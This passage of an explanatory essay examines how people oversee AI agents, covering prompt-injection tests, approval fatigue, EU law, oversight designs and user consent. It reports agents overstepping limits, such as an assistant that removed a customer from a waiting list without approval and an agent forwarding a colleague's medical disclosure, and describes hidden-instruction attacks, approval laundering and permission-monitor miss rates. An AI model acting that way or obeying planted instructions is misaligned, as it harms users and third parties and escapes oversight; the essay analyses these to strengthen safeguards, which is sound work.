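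Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so it is hard to tell from this test how much protection auto mode added. The attacks had been developed against an older model, and attacks developed against the current ones might succeed more often.

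Other tests have found many more misses. OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a company's summary of an independent stress test, reports that auto mode let through 81% of 253 actions when the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. Many got through because the agent could edit project files without triggering the check. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files.

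The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% come from different kinds of cases. Recognising a command that would wipe a disk is easier than deciding whether "clean up my branches" permits deleting shared copies of the code. Anthropic found that when auto mode missed a real case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

### Automation bias and false assurance

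Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite contradictory information, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Unlike habituation, which can happen with any repeated signal, automation bias can occur the first time someone uses an agent.

The August test cannot separate the two, but habituation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have assumed the agent had a good reason. Others may have been in a hurry or may not have understood the command. A warning about automation bias would help only the first group.

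Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of these algorithms. In a 2022 article, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can therefore make matters worse, because having a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and the agency using it shift blame to the reviewer. Green proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight works.

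Approval requests can create the same false assurance. A company could truthfully say that a person approved every command its agent ran, even if that person would have approved six out of seven dangerous ones. If something went wrong, the company could point to her click. (Whether approval amounts to consent is a separate question.)

Green's argument does not show that human oversight is useless. He was writing about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice and welfare, where the person affected usually has no say in which system is used. A user overseeing her own agent has a stronger reason to pay attention and knows what she asked for. An imperfect reviewer can also be better than none, as long as the company does not use that reviewer as a reason to omit other protections.

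### What European law and the security agencies ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the text in European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

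- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

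None of this requires a person to approve every action. It also doesn't guarantee that oversight will work, since a person can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. Claude Code's old approval requests might have done well on a checklist that covered whether a person could refuse an action. The August test was closer to an experiment on effectiveness, and the requests did badly on it. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against a checklist than against a requirement to test.

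Article 14 does not apply yet. Its obligations were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives new dates of December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the same dates for the article itself. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that sorts its owner's email probably would not.

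Security agencies have given more specific advice about agents. On May 1, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance it wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends human approval before actions that are high-impact or hard to undo, such as deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

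Besides approval, the agencies recommend several overlapping protections, including a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They also want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance is not legally binding, and it includes no measurements of how well each protection works.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals after ABC News reported on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted time limit. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

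### Five ways to oversee an agent

Each design requires a different kind of attention. The table compares five designs, using the example of the woman who wants her agent to find a cheaper internet plan.

| Design | What it asks of her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Judge each web page, form and email as it comes up | Attention fades, and a single action may look harmless |
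| Review of plans | Read one outline before the agent starts | The agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may omit a detail |
| Limits set in advance | Decide once what the agent can read, spend and send | She must foresee what it will need, and some rules are hard to express |
| Reversible actions | Notice a mistake in time and undo it | Nobody can recall a leaked document |
| Automated checks with human escalation | Answer occasional requests about suspicious actions | She never sees the dangerous actions that the check misses |

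Approving every action gives a user the most control in theory, but it assumes that she can recognise danger from a single request. Hossain and colleagues point out that the information she needs may be elsewhere. They also cite research on "approval laundering", in which the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved. Careful review of the finished work does not solve this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explains that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code, so a developer could read every line an agent wrote without discovering that it had copied a password while writing.

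Reviewing a plan works best when it covers decisions people know how to make. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, described in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The woman can easily tell whether she wants to cancel her old contract before the new one starts. But reviewing a plan would not protect her from a hidden instruction on a provider's website, because the agent reads the page only after she has approved the plan.

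She could instead check a record of what the agent did, but such records are hard to use. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people looking through an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

Limits set in advance do not depend on her attention while the agent works. If her agent can read only messages from her internet provider, a hidden instruction cannot make it forward her bank statements. Programmers use similar limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code could write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Setting limits in advance is close to what Willison recommends, and it is the only one of the five designs that still protects her if both she and the AI model are completely fooled.

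But good limits are difficult to write. Anthropic calls isolating an agent safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring. A permission system can block a folder or a command, but some rules depend on meaning. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) explains that such a system cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires inspecting the content. The paper examined security rules that programmers had written in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested the true share was lower. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules also became more permissive when the agent asked for approval, so limits may work best when they block an action outright.

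When an action can be undone, people can judge its result instead of a prediction. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there, and shows an AI reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the snapshot. Seeing the changes helps because a command's effect can depend on the workspace. A command to "clean" a project deletes temporary files in one workspace, but deletes the source code in another where someone has changed the command's definition.

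On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing ones, including auto mode. On a second benchmark, where the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, the rate was 7.8% with the new system and 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing ones. The new system blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues designed the second benchmark themselves, to test the weakness their system addresses. They also ran auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier, so the auto mode results may not match those of Anthropic's product.

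Their system works only inside the workspace. It cuts off the network because nobody can reverse an effect that has left the computer. Much of an email agent's work has such effects, though designers can make some of them reversible. The agent could keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days, which would have saved the Meta director's inbox, or wait ten minutes before sending an email. Publishing a medical record or losing someone's place on a waiting list is harder to undo.

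Designers could reserve human approval for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 100 actions a day would ask for approval less than once a day on average. Nearly half of all the actions measured came from software work, so the irreversible share would probably be higher for an agent that mainly sends messages to people.

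Automated checks with human escalation also reduce the number of requests. Claude Code's auto mode first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot influence its decision with them. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

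Referring only blocked actions to the user could give her far more reason to read each request. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. It would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The user would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. About two dangerous actions would still go ahead without her knowledge.

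The coding company Cursor has published figures for a similar system. The system blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures show that the system rarely interrupts people, but not how much harm it prevents.

The designs work better together because they fail in different ways. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, passwords and messages to outsiders can have different kinds of oversight, but that designers should explicitly choose one for each. For the woman's agent, this could mean a spending limit, access to only one provider's emails and an automated check on every website. She would make only two decisions during the task, whether to approve the payment and whether to approve the cancellation, and she understands both.

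### Who should set the defaults

Most people will never choose among these designs, so the default settings largely determine how agents operate. Companies must decide whether the defaults should reflect specialists' judgment of the danger or users' preferences.

The case for specialists is strongest on factual questions. They know which commands can destroy data, and they can study failures across millions of accounts, while a user sees only her own. It would also be unreasonable to expect every Muse user to learn about prompt injection before connecting her calendar.

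The user knows better how much a loss would harm her and how much the agent's help is worth. A retired person with an almost empty inbox and a lawyer with clients' secrets may need different settings. The agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks would rule out most of what people want from an email agent, so someone who understands the danger might reasonably reject that advice.

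Strict defaults can also fail because people switch them off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that frequent approval requests had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. If half of users disabled a default that stops 90% of dangerous actions, it would stop only 45% overall, assuming both groups face similar dangers. A milder default that stops 70% would stop more overall if nearly everyone kept it.

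The "specialists" are usually employees of the company that sells the agent. They have the best data, but their employer gains from fewer interruptions. In February, before auto mode existed, Anthropic argued against laws that would require approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its August results support that claim, but they don't show that companies should be free to set whatever defaults they like. Regulators could instead require companies to publish tests of how many dangerous actions their chosen form of oversight catches, and have outsiders repeat the tests.

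Specialists could reasonably decide which actions count as dangerous or irreversible, while users set their own spending limits and choose which accounts to connect. Users should have less freedom where the harm falls on someone else. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in the agent's settings, and the user's tolerance for risk did not justify risking that customer's place. Claude Code already makes some protections harder to remove than others. For example, auto mode blocks sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders even if the user asks, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

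## Whether using an agent amounts to consent to its risks

When an agent causes a loss, the company that sells it can reply that the user connected her own accounts and clicked "allow". Her click shows that she permitted something, but whether she also consented to the risk depends on what consent requires. Bioethicists have studied that question closely because doctors need permission for acts that would otherwise be assault.

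### Five conditions

In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) describe five elements that bioethicists often use to analyse consent: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. They stress that the last means authorising something, not just going along with it.

For the woman who wants her agent to find a cheaper internet plan, disclosure means that the company tells her the material risks, which are those a reasonable person would need to understand to choose between the alternatives. She needs to know that a stranger's email could make the agent send her documents elsewhere, and that the company cannot fully prevent this. The company can leave out how engineers train language models.

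Understanding means she has taken this in. Beauchamp and Faden ask for substantial understanding, because complete understanding is impossible. She probably meets that standard if she can explain in her own words what might go wrong and how it would harm her, but she doesn't if she thinks she is safe because the agent never sees her password.

A user acts voluntarily if nobody else controls her decision, which is likely if she installed the agent at home for her own use. Most adults are competent to decide, but a man with dementia whose son sets up an agent for him may not be. A user authorises the agent only if she knows that tapping the permission box grants it access, and tapping the box just to make it go away does not count.

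A security specialist could consent to an agent's risks without any disclosure because he already knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* makes the same point about a patient who is a doctor in the relevant field. Disclosure therefore seems to matter mainly because it helps people understand the risks.

Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of "informed consent". It can mean a person's own, well-understood authorisation, or an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. A teenager may understand an operation perfectly and still be too young to give legally valid consent. The opposite is more likely with agents, because a user can satisfy the terms of service with a click while understanding nothing. Doctors have also confused the two meanings. In a 1982 survey, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the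 patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant.

### What the GDPR requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it through a statement or a clear action, so a pre-ticked box is not enough. The organisation using the data must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For health data and other sensitive categories, consent must also be explicit.

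Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is that a company needs the data to perform a contract, so it could argue that an agent must read the woman's bills to do what she asked. An agent may therefore operate lawfully without her consent as the GDPR defines it. If she does consent, she permits a use of her data but does not agree to bear the loss if someone steals it.

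Consent must be specific, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that decides for itself how to reach a goal. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen called this a fundamental challenge to privacy laws in September 2026. In January, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, listed a related risk, that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. The ICO intended its report as early thoughts rather than guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

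Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives organisations more detailed advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The guide suggests letting people give or withdraw consent separately for each category of data, type of use and recipient. It also describes an email-answering agent that receives messages that could contain an attack, has unrestricted access to sensitive information, and acts without supervision. The guide concludes that organisations should not allow this combination, and it makes no exception for users who agree to it.

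The agency addressed ordinary users in October, as Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported. AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* advises them not to let an agent act indefinitely without asking, unless they really need it to and understand the scope of what they are allowing. It warns that someone who accepts every permission out of fatigue is not in control, and that telling an agent to check your email and take care of everything gives it carte blanche. An agent with that much freedom might even accept a contract or give consent on its user's behalf.

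### The argument from choice

The argument that users have accepted the risks of agents has three premises:

1. Adults who know about a risk and freely choose to run it have accepted that risk.
2. People who keep using an agent after warnings know about its risks.
3. They use the agent freely.

If all three are true, these people have accepted the risks. Starr's finding that people tolerate greater risks when they choose them does not show this, because people may tolerate a risk they have misjudged.

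The argument has some force because warnings were easy to find. The Dutch data protection authority issued one against OpenClaw in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. In October CBS News published Hed Kovetz's advice that people be discreet about what they share with personal agents. It seems disrespectful to overrule an adult who has heard such advice and gone ahead anyway.

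Even if using an agent amounts to consent to its risks, a user may accept the danger that remains after a company has taken reasonable care without accepting any extra danger from its carelessness. Similarly, someone who crosses a busy road accepts some risk of an accident, but a driver who hits her while texting is still to blame.

People can also hear a warning without understanding it. In the largest experiment on warnings about agents, most participants noticed nothing wrong while working with a compromised agent. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in clinical trials tend to overestimate the benefits and play down the risks, even after a plain-language explanation.

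Philosophers disagree about whether poor understanding makes consent invalid. According to the encyclopedia, Sreenivasan argues that researchers have done their part if they gave people a real opportunity to understand, while Millum and Bromwich require only that researchers avoid fraud. Others think consent is valid if the person knows that she understands little and still wants to go ahead. On these views, a user who ignored a short, plain notice may have consented. But a company that hid the notice, or relied on a term like "prompt injection", did not give her a fair chance to understand the risk. A doctor who explains something in obscure Latin, foreseeing that the patient won't follow, commits a form of deceit, according to the encyclopedia.

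Missing statistics are less of a problem for consent. Bioethicists generally accept that people can consent to a new treatment whose side effects nobody knows yet. A user could likewise consent to a risk of unknown size if the company told her the size was unknown.

Agents also take actions that their users did not foresee. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to lose a kidney, because people consent to an action under a particular description. A user who asks an agent for a cheaper internet plan authorises it to cancel her old contract, but not to send her bank statement to a stranger. She may still have accepted the risk that it would, as a surgical patient accepts the risk of infection without authorising anyone to infect her. Unforeseen actions therefore do not refute the argument from choice, but they make it harder for her to know how much risk she is accepting.

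Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent to whatever a doctor considers appropriate, but since 2018 American federal rules have allowed people who donate blood in a medical trial to agree to its use in future trials without approving each one. Consent to an agent can go out of date more quickly because updates give agents new abilities. Agreeing in September to an agent that sorts mail does not amount to agreeing to one that can pay bills in December. The AEPD advises people to review what they have connected to an assistant whenever it gains new functions.

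Pressure at work can make the choice less free. Suppose an employer switches on an agent for every mailbox, and an employee fears that objecting will hurt her chances of promotion. Philosophers usually say coercion involves a threat to leave someone much worse off if she refuses, and nobody has threatened this employee. Bioethicists apply a stricter standard and normally consider a patient's consent to join her doctor's study invalid if she has good reason to fear worse care after refusing, even if the doctor threatened nothing. The GDPR's preamble also warns against relying on consent when one side has much more power.

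However, a lack of good alternatives does not always make consent involuntary. A patient can validly consent to an unpleasant drug that is her only chance of survival. Miller and Wertheimer suggest that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. By that test, the employee's consent is doubtful if her employer penalises people who refuse, but a freelancer who reluctantly adopts an agent to keep up with faster competitors has consented. Because Muse is a consumer product, the objection that consent is involuntary probably applies to fewer of its users than of the employees who find a Dot in their work account.

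### Asking too much of consent

A defender of the argument from choice could reply that these objections set an impossible standard. Almost nobody who takes a painkiller or signs a mortgage understands the dangers as well as a pharmacologist or a banker. If consent required expert understanding, most everyday consent would be void and somebody else would have to make our decisions. Doctors are also expected to respect choices they consider mistaken. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who understands the consequences may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life.

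This is a good reply to anyone who thinks consent requires expert knowledge, but Beauchamp and Faden do not require it. A user of an email agent mainly needs to know that strangers can send it instructions, that it may obey them, and that she could lose any data it can read or money it can spend. A company could explain this in less than a minute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that consent should be more robust when a procedure is riskier, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. By that standard, a single tap might be enough to let an agent read a calendar, but before letting it spend from a bank account, the company might explain the danger and ask a question to check that the user understands.

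If a user's consent is invalid, the company cannot use her agreement as an excuse, but that does not automatically justify a ban. The company might have to explain the danger better, give the agent narrower access at first or repay her losses, and she would still be free to use the agent. Stopping her would be paternalistic if she understood the risk and it fell only on her.

### People who never agreed

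The risk rarely falls only on the user, because a mailbox contains other people's messages. Suppose Maria has told her agent to deal with anything about work schedules. Her colleague Daniel emails her that he has epilepsy and asks her to cover two of his shifts while he sees a specialist. The agent finds that shift changes need approval and forwards the whole email to their manager. Daniel had told nobody else at work about his epilepsy. The agent did roughly what Maria asked, and no attacker was involved.

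Daniel is competent, but he meets none of the other conditions of consent. Nobody told him about the agent, so he could not understand the risk, decide whether to take it, or authorise anything. Even if Maria met all five conditions, her consent would cover only her own claims. She can give up her own privacy but not Daniel's, just as she cannot consent to surgery on his behalf.

Daniel relied on Maria's judgment about what to pass on, and she left that judgment to software he did not know she was using. Writing to her already carried the risk that she would forward the email herself, but if she had, he could fairly have complained, even if she didn't mind.

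Human assistants are a harder comparison, since a secretary may also read messages meant for someone else. According to the AEPD's guide for organisations, the data protection analysis is the same whether an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent arranges the same business trip with the same data. An agent that reads Daniel's email is therefore not automatically worse than a secretary. But people who write to a senior manager often know that a secretary may read the message. A secretary would probably hesitate before forwarding a diagnosis, and would not send the whole mailbox to a stranger because of a line of hidden text.

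Daniel's diagnosis is sensitive data under the GDPR, so an organisation that relied on consent would need his explicit consent, not Maria's. If they were friends planning a weekend, the regulation would probably not apply to Maria, because it exempts purely personal and household activities, but it would still apply to the company supplying the agent.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the EU, raised the problem of third parties on December 4. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that people who write to an agent's user are likely to know nothing about the agent. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, but committed not to after the regulator told them this would break the GDPR. The commitment would keep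 Daniel's email out of training data but would not stop an agent from forwarding it.

Maria could ask her regular correspondents for permission, but not everyone who might write to her. The AEPD advises users to think about who else appears in a data source before connecting it, and to limit the agent's access where they can.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can be acceptable. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because the law limits the danger, insurance pays for injuries, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A defence of agents that read other people's mail would need to point to similar conditions, such as limits on what the agents may forward and a clear rule about who pays for any harm.

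### Collective consent and the figure of 4,000

Changes to traffic rules can affect how many people die, yet few people think each citizen must consent to them. If everyone had to agree, a single objector could block any rule. For risks that AI imposes on a whole society, collective consent has to mean acceptance through a fair public process. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have been promoting their own risk tolerances in place of democratic deliberation.

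An Australian survey gives some idea of how much risk the public might accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (UQ, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so people answered before OpenClaw became famous. Noetel, a psychologist, claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

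He compares the forecasters' estimate to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that would be roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the 150 he gives for commercial flights. The figure appears to be an expected value, which multiplies the number of deaths in a possible disaster by the chance of that disaster and spreads the result over the years until 2100, so it doesn't mean AI is killing 600,000 people a year now.

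Noetel's article gives a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but does not show the rest of the calculation. His range matches the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and AI experts estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity and the chance that it would cause extinction. The table below reconstructs the calculation from those estimates, assuming a population of 8 billion, 800 million deaths in a catastrophe short of extinction, and a period of 75 years.

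| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | About 3,900 | About 28,000 |

Both results are close to Noetel's, so he probably used a similar method. If so, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths, although they gave it a chance of only about 1 in 260. If they had ruled out extinction but still put the total chance of catastrophe at 2.13%, the multiple would be about 1,500.

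The comparison also depends on counting total deaths. An expected 590,000 deaths a year would give each person a risk of about 1 in 14,000. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a single flight at 1 in 30 million. AI would therefore be about 2,200 times as dangerous as flying for someone who flies once a year, and about 220 times as dangerous for someone who flies ten times a year.

The forecasts are the least certain part of the calculation, because forecasters build their reputations on questions resolved within a few years and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes decades ahead. Still, the estimates would have to be thousands of times too high for AI to be as safe as aviation by this measure. The figure does not measure whether an email agent is safe.

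Respondents could ask for airline-level safety without giving anything up, so the 94% may overstate how much they would sacrifice for it. When other questions described a trade-off, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers resemble the American polls in which most people think AI is developing too fast. They suggest what the public might decide, but 933 respondents cannot consent or refuse on behalf of a country.

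### Whose judgment should govern

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards. But he argued that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' because it includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it is fair. He later added that experts' measures also contain value judgments. For example, between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer measured by deaths per ton of coal, but more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Noetel's comparison similarly changes depending on whether one counts total deaths or each person's risk.

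In *Risk and Reason* (2002), Cass Sunstein argues that many disagreements between experts and the public come from factual mistakes. He blames the availability heuristic and people's tendency to overlook the new dangers that a precaution can create. He thinks governments should rely on expert assessment and try to correct these mistakes instead of basing laws on them, but that people's values should count once they have the facts right.

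Slovic and Sunstein disagree mainly about how much of the public's judgment is mistaken and who should decide. Sunstein wants to give a large role to trained officials who weigh costs against benefits. Slovic wants the public to take part in the assessment, because experts may not notice their own value judgments.

This debate has mostly concerned hazards that the public fears more than experts do, but agent users are less worried than security specialists. Sunstein's argument supports deferring to specialists on how an attack through email works, since many users do not know that one is possible, but less so on how often attacks succeed, because specialists lack a long record of losses. Slovic's argument supports a user who understands the danger and still values three free hours a week more than the privacy of her inbox, but her values cannot settle whether Daniel's diagnosis should be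 exposed to the same danger.

When the public is more worried than academic AI researchers, Sunstein's argument still applies to factual mistakes, such as a false belief about what current systems can do. It is weaker for long-term dangers, because experts whose estimates of catastrophe range from 2% to 12% cannot tell the public the correct figure. Much of the public's worry may also be about control and fairness, which better forecasts would not resolve.

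Respecting users' calm as a free choice while dismissing the public's worry as ignorance means trusting lay people only when they are unafraid. Treating the worry as wisdom and the calm as a product of advertising is just as selective. But there is good reason to give public objections extra weight when AI affects a whole society, because nobody can opt out of its effects on jobs or elections the way a user who changes her mind can disconnect her agent.
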